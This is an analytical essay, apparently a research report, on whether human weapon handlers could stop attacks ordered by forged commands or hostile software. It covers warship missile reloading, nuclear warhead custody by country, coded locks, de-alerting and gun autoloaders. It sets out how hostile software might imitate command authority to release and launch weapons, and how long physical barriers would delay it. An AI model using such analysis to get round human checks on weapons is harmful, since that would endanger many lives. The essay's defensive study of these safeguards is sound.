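Working time is the hours handlers have spent loading by time *t*, excluding hours when the launcher is travelling to them. If the handlers refuse from the start, working time is zero and only the ready-loaded weapons remain. If they stop partway through, the weapons they have already loaded still count. The result is an upper limit, because some weapons miss and some targets need more than one.

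An airfield's capacity to strike depends almost entirely on how fast crews can reload aircraft. Most aircraft stand without bombs between missions, except any that the base keeps armed on alert, and a practised crew can load a fighter in well under an hour. A destroyer, by contrast, carries many loaded weapons but reloads very slowly.

Naval News estimates that loading one cell at the pier takes up to half an hour, or two cells an hour. At that rate, filling all 96 cells would take 48 hours, which is two days if crews work around the clock and four if they work 12-hour days. The estimate could be low, because *U.S. Navy Tests At-Sea VLS Reloading During Command Drills* (Naval News, 2025) allows that a cell might take longer than half an hour, and it is not clear that either figure includes lifting out the spent canister. *US Navy prioritizes ‘game-changing’ rearming capability for ships*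 (Eckstein, 2023) explains that the work is slow because a crane has to hold each canister of explosives vertically while lowering it into a narrow cell.

The ship also has to reach a port with a suitable crane and a supply of missiles. Suppose that port is 2,000 nautical miles away and the destroyer steams at 20 knots. Each voyage takes 100 hours, so with 48 hours in port, the ship returns to its firing position 248 hours after leaving, a little over ten days later. Until then it can fire at most 96 missiles, whether or not the workers on the pier agree to load more. A refusal would not affect the ship's attack until the second week, or slightly earlier if its missiles had the range to be fired on the way back.

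The fifth premise, that the delay is long enough to matter, therefore holds only after the first salvo. Ten days is ample time for a legitimate government to discover that a ship is acting on false orders and regain control of it. But the delay does nothing to prevent the first salvo, which may do most of the harm. Ten fully loaded destroyers have up to 960 cells between them. If half of those held Tomahawks, which is only a guess, the ships could launch 480 without any help from handlers. American forces hit an average of about 342 targets a day in the 2026 war against Iran, so 480 strikes would match roughly a day and a half of that campaign.

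Once the ten ships had fired all 480 Tomahawks, they would have none left until people loaded more. Handling therefore limits a fleet's attack to one large burst. An attacker would need port workers to cooperate for weeks to sustain a bombardment, but might need very few of the missiles if the aim were only to start a war.

### Reloading at sea

The US Navy wants to shorten the gap between the first salvo and the second by loading missiles away from port. It wants this because of the risk of a war with China, whose missiles can reach many American bases in the western Pacific. A destroyer that returns to port for more missiles leaves the fight and may be an easy target at the pier.

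Carlos Del Toro, then the U.S. Navy's civilian head, said in remarks the Navy published in October 2024 that true at-sea rearming had "eluded us" since the vertical launchers first appeared. Naval News reports that the Navy's earlier efforts had trouble with ship motion in moderate seas, and that the Navy gave them up after the Cold War, when it no longer faced a comparable rival.

Del Toro was speaking about a trial on 11 October 2024 off San Diego. According to *Navy Demonstrates First At-sea Reloading of Vertical Launching System* (McMahon, 2024), the supply ship USNS Washington Chambers steamed alongside the cruiser USS Chosin and passed a missile canister across on cables, as ships already do with food and other stores. Sailors on the cruiser then used a hydraulic device called TRAM to move the canister along rails on top of the launcher, tilt it upright and lower it into a cell.

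The canister was empty. Naval News calls it an instrumented test canister, which fits McMahon's account if sensors had taken the missile's place. The trial showed that a crew could put one canister into one cell while both ships were moving, in waves of perhaps one to two and a half metres. A canister holding a missile would be much heavier, and a mistake would be far more serious. The Navy did not disclose how long the loading took, so the trial gives no reload rate for the formula.

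The Navy tried other equipment in July 2025, during a large exercise off Norfolk, Virginia. According to *NAVELSG Supports High-End Combat Logistics During Large Scale Exercise 2025* (Hernandez, 2025), cargo handlers and crane operators moved canisters from the crane ship SS Gopher State to the destroyer USS Farragut, filling cells at the front and back of the destroyer at the same time. The handlers were active-duty and reserve sailors from a specialist cargo unit. Hernandez calls the transfer a missile reload but does not say whether the canisters held missiles.

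Naval News adds that the handlers used different methods at the two ends of the destroyer. The crane lowered canisters directly into the forward cells, as it would at a pier. At the back, the handlers attached a frame over the launcher and brought across a second mechanism that held two canisters at once. But Gopher State was anchored alongside the destroyer, so the trial did not include the hardest part of the earlier one, loading between two ships under way.

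By a rough calculation, the frame could cut loading time to a third of what it takes at a pier. A destroyer of Farragut's type has 32 cells forward and 64 aft. If the crane loaded one forward cell every half hour and the frame loaded two aft cells in the same time, both groups would be full after 16 hours. That rate is an assumption, and bad weather or a shortage of trained cargo handlers could easily undo the gain.

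Loading at sea would spare a ship the voyage to port even if it were no faster than loading in port. The table continues the example of a destroyer 2,000 nautical miles from port that has fired everything. It assumes that a supply ship arrives after one day, that handlers fill two cells an hour without a break, and that they refill the ship once.

| Time after the first salvo | Total weapons if handlers refuse | Total if they reload in port | Total if they reload at sea |
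|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| 2 days | 96 | 96 | 144 |
| 3 days | 96 | 96 | 192 |
| 11 days | 96 | 192 | 192 |

The column for reloading at sea shows an optimistic case, since ships do not normally stay connected for two days. A captain might take on a dozen missiles and leave, but even those, if loaded on the second day, would extend the attack more than a week sooner than a full load from port.

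At-sea reloading has mixed effects on the barrier. It would shorten the pause in an attack, leaving a legitimate commander less time to intervene. But it would also make a refusal by handlers take effect on the second or third day instead of the eleventh, and it does not reduce the number of people whose help the attacker needs. Sailors operate TRAM's powered machinery, and the crew of a second ship have to bring the missiles, hold a steady course alongside and send them across. Either crew could end the transfer by steering away.

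Del Toro said in October 2024 that the Navy would begin fielding TRAM in two to three years, between October 2026 and October 2027, so in late 2026 the device was not yet overdue. He had left office by the time of the Farragut trial, which suggests that the Navy's interest did not depend on him, although by then it was testing more than one design. Neither trial showed that a warship could take on live missiles in the open ocean at a useful rate. Until a trial shows this, the pierside figure is safer to use.

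### Running out of missiles, and of people to service the machine

When a navy's stores are nearly empty, its reload rate depends on how fast factories deliver, not on whether crews can load two cells an hour. Dubber and Lazar's point that supply limits a rogue weapon applies at this later stage, and it gets stronger the more a navy has fired in recent wars. On 1 October 2026 the US Navy awarded Raytheon $24.4 billion for SM-6 interceptors, as the Pentagon tried to rebuild stocks that wars in the Middle East had depleted (Stone, 2026, *US Navy awards RTX’s Raytheon $24.4B for SM-6 missiles amid stockpile concerns*). A navy short of stock might also send its ships out with some cells empty.

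Some ready-loaded weapons also need attention while they wait or fight. A canister in a ship's cell can go unopened for years, so it greatly weakens the barrier that human handling provides. A ground robot with a gun needs far more attention, because its battery drains, its ammunition runs out, and mud collects on its tracks and gun.

In 2025, Ukraine's Third Separate Assault Brigade reported that one of its units had used a remotely controlled ground robot with a heavy machine gun to hold a front-line position for about 45 days. By the brigade's account, soldiers serviced and reloaded the robot about every 48 hours, or some 22 times in all. The figures are the unit's own, and the unit may have understated how often the robot broke down because it was proud of the machine. The account is unusual in giving a servicing interval. Reports about armed robots more often include how long the machine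 stayed in position than what people did to keep it there.

The ready-loaded weapons in the formula were, for that robot, the ammunition it carried. If the soldiers had stopped coming, it could have kept firing for about two days at its usual pace, and for much less time in a heavy attack. A commander who had lost control of the robot could therefore have waited for it to run out, provided that it was not pointing at anyone in the meantime. The soldiers who serviced it would also have known which stretch of front it covered. They are among the handlers of ready-loaded weapons most likely to notice a change of target, because they had to return to the same machine every other day and it could have fired on them.

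## Nuclear warheads kept apart from missiles and aircraft

Several nuclear-armed states store most of their warheads separately from their missiles. A missile may therefore be ready in its launcher but unable to carry out a nuclear attack, because its warhead is in a bunker some distance away. The barrier argument's first premise, that the weapon is not already loaded, can then hold for the warhead even when the missile is already in its launcher.

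Separate custody can put distance, a second organisation and hours of work between an order and a strike. A convoy or train has to carry the warhead along a route that guards can close and satellites can watch. The second organisation has its own commanders, so a missile unit that received a false launch order would still have to get a warhead from them. The work consists of releasing the warhead, moving it, preparing it and mating it to the missile or aircraft.

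A country may have only some of these protections. An air force that stores its bombs a few kilometres from its bombers, under the same commander, is protected by a short distance and several hours of work, but not by a second organisation. A foreign pilot may sit a few metres above an American bomb but be unable to reach it without American help.

### Which warheads are already on missiles

No nuclear-armed state publishes a full account of where its warheads are, so the figures are estimates. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Kristensen and Korda (2026) put the world's usable stockpile at about 9,745 warheads in January 2026. They count 4,012 of these as deployed, which includes warheads at bases with operational forces as well as those on missiles. A bomb in a bunker beside a runway therefore counts as deployed even though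 nobody has loaded it onto an aircraft. The table separates the two groups where the estimates allow.

| State | On missiles | At air bases | In other storage | Stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,596 | 200 | 2,604 | 4,400 |
| United States | 1,370 | 400–420 | 1,930 | 3,700 |
| China | up to 34 | none counted | 586 | 620 |
| France | 280, including air bases | see left | 10 | 290 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | none | 105 | 225 |
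| India | up to 12 | none counted | 178 | 190 |
| Pakistan | none counted | none counted | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | none counted | none counted | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | none counted | none counted | 60 | 60 |

Separate storage would not stop the first salvo from American land-based missiles and submarines, because their warheads are kept on the missiles all the time. The United States has 400 intercontinental missiles in silos, each with one warhead, and about 970 warheads on submarines. The people who could still stop a launch are the launch crews and the commanders above them.

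American bombers have not routinely stood alert with nuclear weapons on board since President George H. W. Bush ended the practice in September 1991. About 200 cruise missiles and 100 bombs are stored at bomber bases, and the rest of the bomber weapons are in central storage. A false order to attack with bombers would require much the same work as a conventional raid, with a load crew and a lift truck, but under stricter guard. However, no outside organisation would have to agree, because the Air Force owns both the bomber and the bomb.

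Russia stores about 1,794 non-strategic nuclear warheads (those for shorter-range missiles, aircraft, ships and air defence) and some 810 strategic ones. A separate organisation, the defence ministry's 12th Main Directorate, guards, maintains and transports them. It answers to the ministry, not to the army, navy or air force. A brigade with Iskander missiles, which can carry conventional or nuclear warheads, has to get the nuclear ones from the directorate.

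Russian forces practise this handover. In May 2024 the defence ministry announced that missile troops had collected training warheads, fitted them to Iskander missiles and driven to launch positions. It did not say how long this took. Warheads may not have far to travel to reach the missiles, because Russia has smaller stores at its bases as well as large national ones. Governments can also move stores forward. Russia has upgraded a depot near Asipovichy in Belarus with a rail transfer site, several layers of fencing and other features typical of nuclear storage. However, Kristensen and Korda found no conclusive public evidence that warheads had arrived there by January 2026.

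The directorate's guards may have come close to being tested in June 2023, when the Wagner mercenary company mutinied. Ukraine's military intelligence chief told Reuters that Wagner fighters had reached a nuclear storage site called Voronezh-45 and found its doors shut. Reuters could not confirm that they got there, and the White House said it had seen no sign that any weapons were at risk. Even if the story is true, keeping out armed men is little evidence that the guards would refuse a convincing release order sent by software.

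India has long kept its warheads apart from its launchers, but that seems to be changing. It now puts some missiles in sealed canisters, which make it awkward to add a warhead at the last minute. It also sends submarines on occasional patrols, and a crew at sea could not collect warheads from a store on land. On this basis, Kristensen and Korda estimate that India may have started to place about 12 warheads on a single submarine, a number they give with considerable uncertainty.

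The case that Pakistan is changing its practice is weaker, because it rests on reasons to expect a change rather than evidence that one has happened. Pakistan is developing sea-launched weapons, which would raise the same difficulty as India's submarines, but it is still testing them. A short-range missile meant to stop an invading army would also be of little use if its warhead were far away when the army arrived. For now, the Strategic Plans Division, a military body that manages the arsenal, has custody of the warheads, and SIPRI estimates that none of Pakistan's 170 warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

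### China's silos and China's warheads

China keeps nearly all its nuclear warheads apart from their launchers. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) describes how the army's Rocket Force, which operates the land-based missiles, divides the work among nine numbered bases. Bases 61 to 66 run the missile brigades. Base 67 oversees the central nuclear stockpile, whose main store is a hardened site in the Qinling mountains. Each missile base also has an "equipment inspection" unit, which stores, manages and transports the warheads assigned to that base's brigades.

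Part of this account comes from *Dancers at the Knife's Edge*, a study of Chinese warhead management by Matthew Bruzzese, which the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute published in March 2026. As Kristensen and colleagues report it, the inspection units coordinate warhead transfers with logistics regiments, which may carry the warheads to the brigades by road and rail. At the new silo fields, the brigade's own personnel probably attach the warheads to the missiles on site. For other brigades, this work probably happens at the base level.

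Separate custody is a weaker check in China than in Russia, because Base 67, which stores the warheads, and the missile brigades both belong to the Rocket Force. The check comes from above them, from the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body through which Xi Jinping commands the armed forces. The commission controls the stores and would have to order the warheads out. Software that could imitate it convincingly might therefore be able to give orders to both the storekeepers and the launch crews.

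Software would need to send more than one order. Analysts describe six stages of alert: day-to-day readiness, three levels of preparation, an order that sets the time and instructions for launch, and the launch order. A launch order that arrived without the earlier ones would reach people whose missiles had no warheads on them, and it would look very odd to them. The stage at which warheads leave storage is not public, but the system is designed for a crisis that builds over time, so people would have several chances to ask whether the crisis is real.

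SIPRI estimates that China has up to 34 warheads on launchers, up from 24 a year earlier and about 5 per cent of its stockpile. The estimate is based partly on the Pentagon's suggestion that a few mobile battalions may receive warheads during exercises, and partly on what American officials have privately told SIPRI's researchers about submarines. A Type 094 submarine carries 12 missiles, so one submarine with a single warhead on each missile would account for about a third of the 34.

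Even this small number is doubtful. Arming a submarine in peacetime would mean giving the navy custody of warheads, and the Central Military Commission has historically been reluctant to give custody to any of the armed services. Xi has also purged senior officers, including the leaders of the Rocket Force, and Kristensen and colleagues think this makes him unlikely to hand warheads to the military under normal circumstances. If they are right, Xi's distrust of his generals is one reason China keeps its warheads in storage.

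China has built 320 silos for solid-fuel missiles in three desert fields, Yumen, Hami and Yulin. In December 2025 the Pentagon said that China had probably loaded missiles into more than 100 of them. Korda (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* that his team at the Federation of American Scientists, which monitors the fields using commercial satellite images, had not found enough evidence to corroborate this. He acknowledges that the Pentagon may have relied on human sources or intercepted communications.

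A later search of images from several satellite companies also found no widespread loading. The team saw covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen in spring 2024, but the covers were too low to load a missile beneath them. They probably hid repairs to silo lids, which American intelligence had reported to be faulty because of corruption.

Even if the Pentagon is right that more than 100 silos hold missiles, those missiles do not necessarily carry warheads. Missiles and warheads have separate custodians, and a solid-fuel missile can stay in its silo for a long time without a warhead. China may want to wait until a crisis to attach the warheads, as a signal to an enemy. It also has little need to keep the missiles armed in peacetime if it expects tension to rise before an attack, and if some of its mobile missiles, hidden in mountain tunnels, would survive one.

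The number of warheads also does not show whether they are on missiles. Kristensen and colleagues can reproduce the Pentagon's count of more than 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. Warheads assigned to silos may still be stored in a mountain, just as a bomb on the flying schedule may not yet be assembled.

### How much time separation adds

China publishes no times for moving and mating warheads, but a simple calculation shows what determines them:

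time until *n* missiles are armed = release time + transport time + mating time × (*n* ÷ number of crews)

Suppose storekeepers take two hours to release the first warheads, the drive takes two hours, and one crew needs three hours to mate one warhead. These times are invented, and real ones could be much longer. The formula also assumes that later warheads arrive before the crews need them.

| Force | Crews | First missiles armed | All missiles armed |
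|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile brigade with 12 launchers | 2 | 7 hours | 22 hours |
| Field with 110 silos | 5 | 7 hours | 70 hours |

A government worried about a false order should look mainly at the first figure, because one nuclear missile could kill hundreds of thousands of people. A barrier that delays the hundredth missile until the third day helps little if the first can leave after seven hours, though seven hours is still far more time than a missile already fitted with its warhead allows.

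China may soon shorten the drive by storing warheads closer to its silos. Yumen and Hami have underground installations that could serve as local warhead stores, though one at Yumen was still under construction in March 2026. The Hami field covers about 1,030 square kilometres and would be some 32 kilometres across if it were square, so a store inside it would be close to every silo. In the example above, that might save an hour or two, but mating the warheads to the missiles would take as long as before.

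The Rocket Force teaches soldiers to do each other's jobs so that a unit can keep working after losses. A launch vehicle driver, for example, might also learn to fire the missile. If the people who mate warheads to missiles are trained the same way, they would be easier to replace, and a few refusals would cause less delay.

The DF-26 is another risk to the barrier. This missile has a range of about 4,000 kilometres and can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Some analysts have suggested that crews can switch the warheads quickly, perhaps after the missile is on its vehicle. Kristensen and colleagues think the special equipment, software and personnel that a nuclear mission needs probably limit this. They attribute about 100 nuclear warheads to the DF-26 force. If crews could switch warheads in the field, the barrier would depend almost entirely on how far from the missiles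 those nuclear warheads were kept.

Early-warning systems give China a stronger reason to keep warheads on its missiles than anything described above. The Pentagon believes that China wants to be able to launch its missiles after detecting an attack but before the attack lands. It says that Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an incoming missile within 90 seconds of launch, and that an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. That is too little time to bring a warhead out of a tunnel and mate it, so a missile in a silo could be launched in time only if it already carried its warhead. If China armed all 320 new silos with one warhead each, it would have nearly ten times as many mated warheads as SIPRI estimates it has now.

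Kristensen and colleagues warn against treating this as settled. China might want the silos and satellites so that it can disperse its forces and launch quickly in a crisis, loading warheads onto the missiles as tension rises. The barrier would then exist only when there is no crisis.

### How the United States gave up separation

The United States once relied heavily on separation. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the country's nuclear weapons at the start of 1947. At the time, an American bomb's nuclear core, the plutonium or uranium that makes the nuclear explosion possible, could be kept away from the casing and its conventional explosives. The early bombs also took dozens of specialists about two days to assemble.

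Military leaders asked for custody of atomic bombs, and President Truman refused in July 1948. According to the diary of James Forrestal, his defence secretary, Truman did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. Truman was worried about a rogue officer, but withholding custody would have protected just as well against a forged order, because an air base that had only bomb casings could not carry out a nuclear attack, whatever message it received.

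The separation then weakened in stages. During the Korean War, President Truman let the Air Force take bomb casings overseas, and in April 1951 he transferred nine nuclear cores to it. President Eisenhower handed over many more, because his government feared that a surprise Soviet attack would destroy the central stores or arrive before anyone could distribute the weapons. For some of the most powerful bombs, the civilian commission kept custody only on paper, by naming the military officers who held them at the bases as its representatives.

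In 1957 weapons with a sealed core began to enter service. Their nuclear material and conventional explosives were built into a single unit. They were ready much faster, and the design suited missiles, which have no crew to insert a core on the way to the target. But nobody could keep a sealed weapon's nuclear material separate, so whoever had the weapon had that too. In 1967 President Johnson gave the military custody of the finished weapons that the commission still held.

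By then the government could use coded locks instead of physical separation to control its nuclear weapons. Members of a congressional committee had toured NATO bases in Europe in late 1960 and were alarmed to find American bombs on allied aircraft, in some cases guarded by little more than one American sentry. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for the American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. The lock, called a permissive action link, blocks the weapon's arming system until someone enters a code held by a higher authority. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

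A coded lock protects against some threats better than storing warheads separately does. A thief, a rebellious unit or an allied government could have the weapon and still be unable to detonate it. The lock also hardly delays a legitimate commander, so the military could accept it while keeping its weapons ready.

The speed of a coded lock is a drawback against software inside a command system. The lock checks whether the code is right but cannot check whether the person or program that sent it had the authority to do so. If an illegitimate order arrived with a valid code, the lock would open as quickly as it would for the president. If the warheads were stored two hours away, the order would still take two hours to carry out, and people would have to do the work during that time. When the United States replaced distance with codes, it exchanged a physical barrier for one that depends on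 information, which is what hostile software would be best placed to get.

Some mated weapons lack even this lock. Since the 1990s, American submarine crews have needed a code from outside the boat to fire their missiles. British crews, as far as is publicly known, can fire theirs without one, so the protection comes from the crew and its procedures.

### American bombs for allied aircraft

Coded locks were first introduced because of US nuclear weapons in Europe, and newer versions of those weapons are still there. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the United States keeps 100 to 120 B61-12 bombs at six or seven air bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Türkiye and possibly the United Kingdom. Some allied pilots would drop them in a war, but the US Air Force has custody of them in peacetime, even on bases that belong to the host country.

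These bombs are stored very close to the aircraft, in vaults beneath the hangar floors. The barrier is the division of tasks between the two governments. Americans would have to open the vault, release the bomb and supply the code, and the host country would have to provide the aircraft and the pilot. An illegitimate order to only the Americans or only the allied air force would therefore not produce an allied aircraft armed with a nuclear bomb.

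This may be the best example of a second organisation, because the two sides have separate national chains of command. But they share NATO's planning and communications, so a false message in a channel both trusted could mislead both. The arrangement also covers few weapons, since even 120 bombs are only about 3 per cent of the American stockpile.

### The case for taking warheads off missiles

Since the end of the Cold War, some researchers have argued that the nuclear powers should go back to storing warheads separately. This is one of the more drastic forms of de-alerting, the general term for measures that make missiles slower to launch. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, and the Princeton researchers Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel made the case in *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert*, published in Scientific American in 1997. Pavel Podvig and Javier Serrat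 made a narrower proposal in *Lock Them Up*, a 2017 study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research.

Blair and his co-authors start from the danger of a launch by mistake or without authority. Leaders who plan to fire before an attack lands have only minutes to decide whether a warning is real. In the paper's example, from January 1995, Russian radar operators took a Norwegian scientific rocket for a possible missile, and the alarm reached President Yeltsin before the Russians concluded that the rocket was no threat. The safeguards worked then and have worked ever since, as defenders of alert forces point out, but a few decades without a disaster cannot rule out a risk of, say, one in 200 a year, which would still be intolerable. SIPRI estimates that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads were on high alert in January 2026, so the danger that Blair and his co-authors described remains.

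Advocates of separation also argue that it would give leaders time to discover an error, because putting warheads back on missiles would take at least hours, and days or weeks for a large force. The usual objection is that in a crisis each side would race to mate its warheads, fearing that whichever finished first might attack while the other was still defenceless. The US government's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review rejected de-alerting for this reason.

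The race to arm missiles is dangerous mainly when warheads are concentrated in a few places. If each side can arm ten missiles a day and one starts six hours early, that side leads by two or three missiles. Such a lead would achieve almost nothing against several hundred silos and a few submarines at sea. But if the other side keeps all its warheads in a dozen stores, three missiles with four warheads each could strike every store.

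Keeping warheads in separate stores assumes that the stores are safe from attack. Blair and his co-authors wanted each side to keep enough survivable weapons that neither would gain by striking first. Critics answer that a store is a fixed target, and that an attacker might not need nuclear weapons to hit it. In May 2025 India used conventional weapons against Pakistani air and missile bases that Kristensen and Korda say are thought to have nuclear missions. Both governments took care to keep the conflict conventional. Still, a state that expected such strikes on its stores would have a strong reason to move the warheads out early. Deep tunnels and more stores would help, although each additional store would also need guarding.

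Separation also depends on people handling the warheads safely. Each removal or return means lifting a nuclear weapon and sometimes moving it by road. In 1964 a technician's mistake at a Minuteman silo in South Dakota caused a small explosion that knocked the warhead off the missile, and it fell about 23 metres to the bottom of the silo. In 1981 a crane in Scotland dropped a Poseidon missile several metres during a transfer to a submarine. Neither accident caused a nuclear explosion. Custody can also fail, as it did at Minot in 2007, when nuclear-armed missiles left their store by mistake. This objection is strongest against schemes that move warheads back and forth for exercises. If the warheads stay in the store for years, crews may handle them less than they do now.

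A state that removed its warheads would want to know that its rival had done the same. The 1997 article could cite the inspections that the United States and Russia were already making of each other's missile sites under an arms control treaty. Such inspections no longer have a treaty basis, because New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. The dispute over China's silos suggests that satellites alone may not be enough, since outside researchers cannot confirm whether more than 100 large missiles are in the ground, and a warhead is far smaller.

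As a partial answer, Podvig and Serrat proposed that Russia and the United States move their non-strategic weapons in Europe from operational bases to a small number of central stores. Inspectors would then visit the bases to confirm that no nuclear weapons were there. Showing that a bunker is empty is much easier than counting the warheads in a full one, and it reveals nothing about how warheads are made. The race to put warheads back on missiles and aircraft would also matter less, because both countries would still have their strategic weapons. But the proposal would make permanent a separation that Russia says it already practises, and would leave the most dangerous warheads, the 3,000 or so strategic ones on alert, where they are.

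Warheads are hardest to keep apart from missiles on submarines. A submarine hides at sea so that its missiles will survive an attack, and it would be an easy target if it had to return to port to collect warheads from a store. Blair and his co-authors proposed lower states of readiness for submarines, which would keep the warheads on board but make the crew take longer to launch. These measures would delay a launch, but they would not give a second organisation the power to block it, and other countries would find them almost impossible to check from outside. Excluding submarines would leave out about 970 of the 1,370 warheads on American missiles and all of the British ones.

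On balance, the case for separation is good for bombers and non-strategic weapons, where the states concerned mostly practise it already. It is plausible for land-based missiles if the warhead stores are numerous and well protected and if some submarines remain armed. The case is poor for submarines. De-alerting could therefore reduce the number of weapons a false order might launch within minutes, but is unlikely to bring it to zero.

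### False orders and false warnings from software

The 1997 article is mainly about faulty warnings, worn-out equipment and disobedient officers, but its reasoning applies to compromised software with little change. Blair later made this connection in a 2017 *New York Times* article, where he wrote that a Pentagon investigation in the 1990s had found a weakness through which outsiders might have sent a launch order to American missile submarines, and that the Navy changed its procedures as a result.

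AI probably has little direct part in launch decisions today. Kristensen and Korda say that it contributes to many nuclear command and communication systems, but that analysts assume it is mainly used for supporting tasks, such as predicting maintenance needs, running training simulators and routine monitoring. Governments keep these systems very secret, so the assumption is hard to check. Maintenance software would also be close to the custody records that a storekeeper uses to see which warhead is due to move and where.

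Separation protects best when software produces a false warning but a legitimate leader still makes the decision. In November 1979 the computers of the North American air defence command showed a large Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked radar and satellite data and found no sign of an attack. A leader whose warheads are in storage cannot respond to such a warning within minutes, even if he believes it. Any missiles would land within half an hour, so he would know whether the warning was true before anyone had mated a warhead.

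A forged order is harder to deal with, because nothing happens after half an hour to expose it. Separation gives legitimate commanders hours to notice convoys leaving the stores, but only if they can learn of it in a way the software does not control. A second organisation helps most if its orders come through a different channel from the missile unit's, or if its commander has to speak to a known person before releasing any warheads. If the same network carries both sets of orders, the second organisation adds labour and witnesses but may not add an independent check.

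Software could also do great harm without ordering a launch. If it sent false instructions to take warheads out of storage, an adversary might see the convoys by satellite and would then have good reason to expect an attack. It might arm its own missiles or strike the storage sites. Any state that relies on separation therefore needs to protect the order to release warheads as carefully as the order to fire them, and needs a way to tell its rivals quickly that a movement was a mistake.

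## Autoloaders and automated magazines

An autoloader lets a gun fire repeatedly without anyone handling ammunition between shots, whereas a nuclear warhead stored away from its missile can't be used until people bring the two together. People still fill the gun's magazine beforehand, and its size determines how long the gun can fire before they have to refill it.

### How a tank gun loads itself

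The T-72, a Soviet tank from the 1970s that Russia still uses, has a fairly simple autoloader. Its magazine is a carousel, a ring of 22 trays that turns on the floor beneath the turret. Each round comes in two pieces, a projectile and the propellant charge that fires it. The crew puts one of each in every tray before a battle, and the loading system records which type of projectile each tray holds.

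The gunner first selects a type of round, such as armour-piercing. The carousel turns until a tray holding that type is under the hoist, and the barrel tilts to a fixed angle so that its rear end lines up with the loading gear. The hoist lifts the tray, and a motor-driven rammer pushes in the projectile and then the charge. The breech, a heavy steel block, closes behind them. The barrel then returns to its aim, and the gunner can fire. The cycle takes about eight seconds.

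At that pace the carousel empties in about three minutes. The tank carries roughly 20 more rounds elsewhere in the hull and turret, but the crew has to move those by hand.

An autoloader replaces one soldier. A T-72 has a crew of three, while the American Abrams has four because a human loader feeds its gun. Soviet tanks have had autoloaders since the 1960s, and French, Japanese and South Korean designers later adopted them. Armies that kept the human loader did so partly because they doubted the machine and partly because a fourth soldier can stand watch and help repair the tank. Replacing the loader removes little protection against a false order, because the loader, unlike the gunner and commander, usually cannot see the target.

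### Why a howitzer is harder

A howitzer fires shells in a high arc at targets that its crew cannot see, often more than 20 kilometres away. The standard Western calibre (the inside width of the barrel) is 155 mm, and one shell of that size weighs over 40 kilograms. *Picatinny's Extended Range Cannon Artillery autoloader begins testing* (Rider, 2021) lists the loading steps in order. Someone selects a shell and fuze to suit the target and enough propellant for the distance, then sets the fuze, loads the shell, loads the propellant behind it and closes the breech.

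The propellant causes much of the difficulty. A T-72's main charge is the same for every shot, so the autoloader only has to push it in, but a howitzer crew varies the charge to change the range. Modern charges come as short cylinders, and the crew might load one for a near target and five or six for a far one. An autoloader has to pick out the right number, place them behind the shell and keep them there until the breech closes. The charge has no metal case, so the breech has to seal in the hot gas, and a separate primer has to light the powder. The rammer also has to wedge the shell into the barrel, because a loose shell could slide back when the barrel points upwards.

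US Army engineers at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey tackled these problems one at a time. Their first autoloader handled only one type of shell and one type of charge. The next had to handle all the Army's shells, fuzes and charges, which differ in shape, size and weight. The barrel also had to be in the right position and still during loading, despite the violent shaking from each shot. Jimmy Lee, who led the work, told Rider that the hardest part was coordinating the motion controls and testing the software.

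The variety of ammunition that complicates an autoloader is also a reason to have guns. In *The Urgent Need for Accelerating Cannon Artillery Development*, Carlucci and his Army colleagues (2026) point out that a gun crew can switch immediately from high explosive to smoke, whereas the contents of a rocket pod are fixed at the factory. They also warn that engineers cannot design the gun, shell and charge separately and expect good results. A new charge intended to add range may therefore require changes to the autoloader as well.

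Some self-propelled howitzers automate only part of the loading process. On the German PzH 2000 and the original South Korean K9, a machine moves the heavy shell into place and a soldier adds the propellant charge by hand. This saves the most tiring work, but the gun still cannot fire a second shot unless someone inside loads another charge.

### How long a full magazine lasts

For a fully automated gun, a simple division gives the time before people have to handle ammunition again:

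minutes of fire = rounds in the magazine ÷ rounds fired per minute

The Sigma 155, an Israeli howitzer on a ten-wheeled truck, carries 40 complete rounds and fires eight a minute, according to Army Recognition's *Elbit America and Anduril team up on the Sigma 155* (2026). At that rate, its ammunition lasts five minutes. The machine selects the ammunition, sets the fuze, loads the gun and aims it, while a commander, gunner and driver stay in an armoured cabin.

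The M109A7 Paladin, the US Army's current tracked howitzer, has an electric rammer but relies on its crew to load. Army Recognition's *U.S. Army Orders More M109A7 Paladin Howitzers in $535M Firepower Sustainment Deal* (2026) says it carries 42 shells and 31 propellant canisters, and fires four rounds a minute for three minutes, then one a minute. At those rates, firing every shell would take 33 minutes. If each shot used a whole canister, the propellant would run out after 22 minutes, with 11 shells left.

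The Sigma runs out of ammunition much sooner, but only because it fires so much faster. In five minutes, a battery of six Sigmas could fire 240 shells with 18 people on board. Six M109A7s could fire 84 in the same time, with 24 people on board if each has its standard crew of four. (Army Recognition's article on the Sigma gives a figure of six to eight people per gun for M109 operations, which may include the crew of the ammunition carrier that accompanies it.) These shell counts are upper limits, because barrels heat up and a crew that stays in one place for five minutes risks return fire.

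Once a magazine is full, a refusal by handlers comes too late to stop the first salvo, as it does with a destroyer's loaded missile cells. A pause that begins after five minutes of shelling does not support the barrier argument's fifth premise, that the delay is long enough to matter. A legitimate commander would be unlikely to learn of a false order in those five minutes, let alone cancel it.

If people refuse to refill its magazine, each Sigma can fire only 40 shells. A faster autoloader would use up those shells sooner, whereas a larger magazine would let the gun fire more shells over a longer time.

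Refilling can also be partly mechanical. South Korea's K10, an armoured vehicle that accompanies the K9, carries about 100 rounds and passes them to the gun on a conveyor at up to 12 a minute, so it could replace 40 rounds in under four minutes. Soldiers still drive the K10 and stock it from trucks or a depot. This moves the manual work from the gun line back to the supply point, where the handlers know even less about the targets. Engineers are building robots to do more of the refilling.

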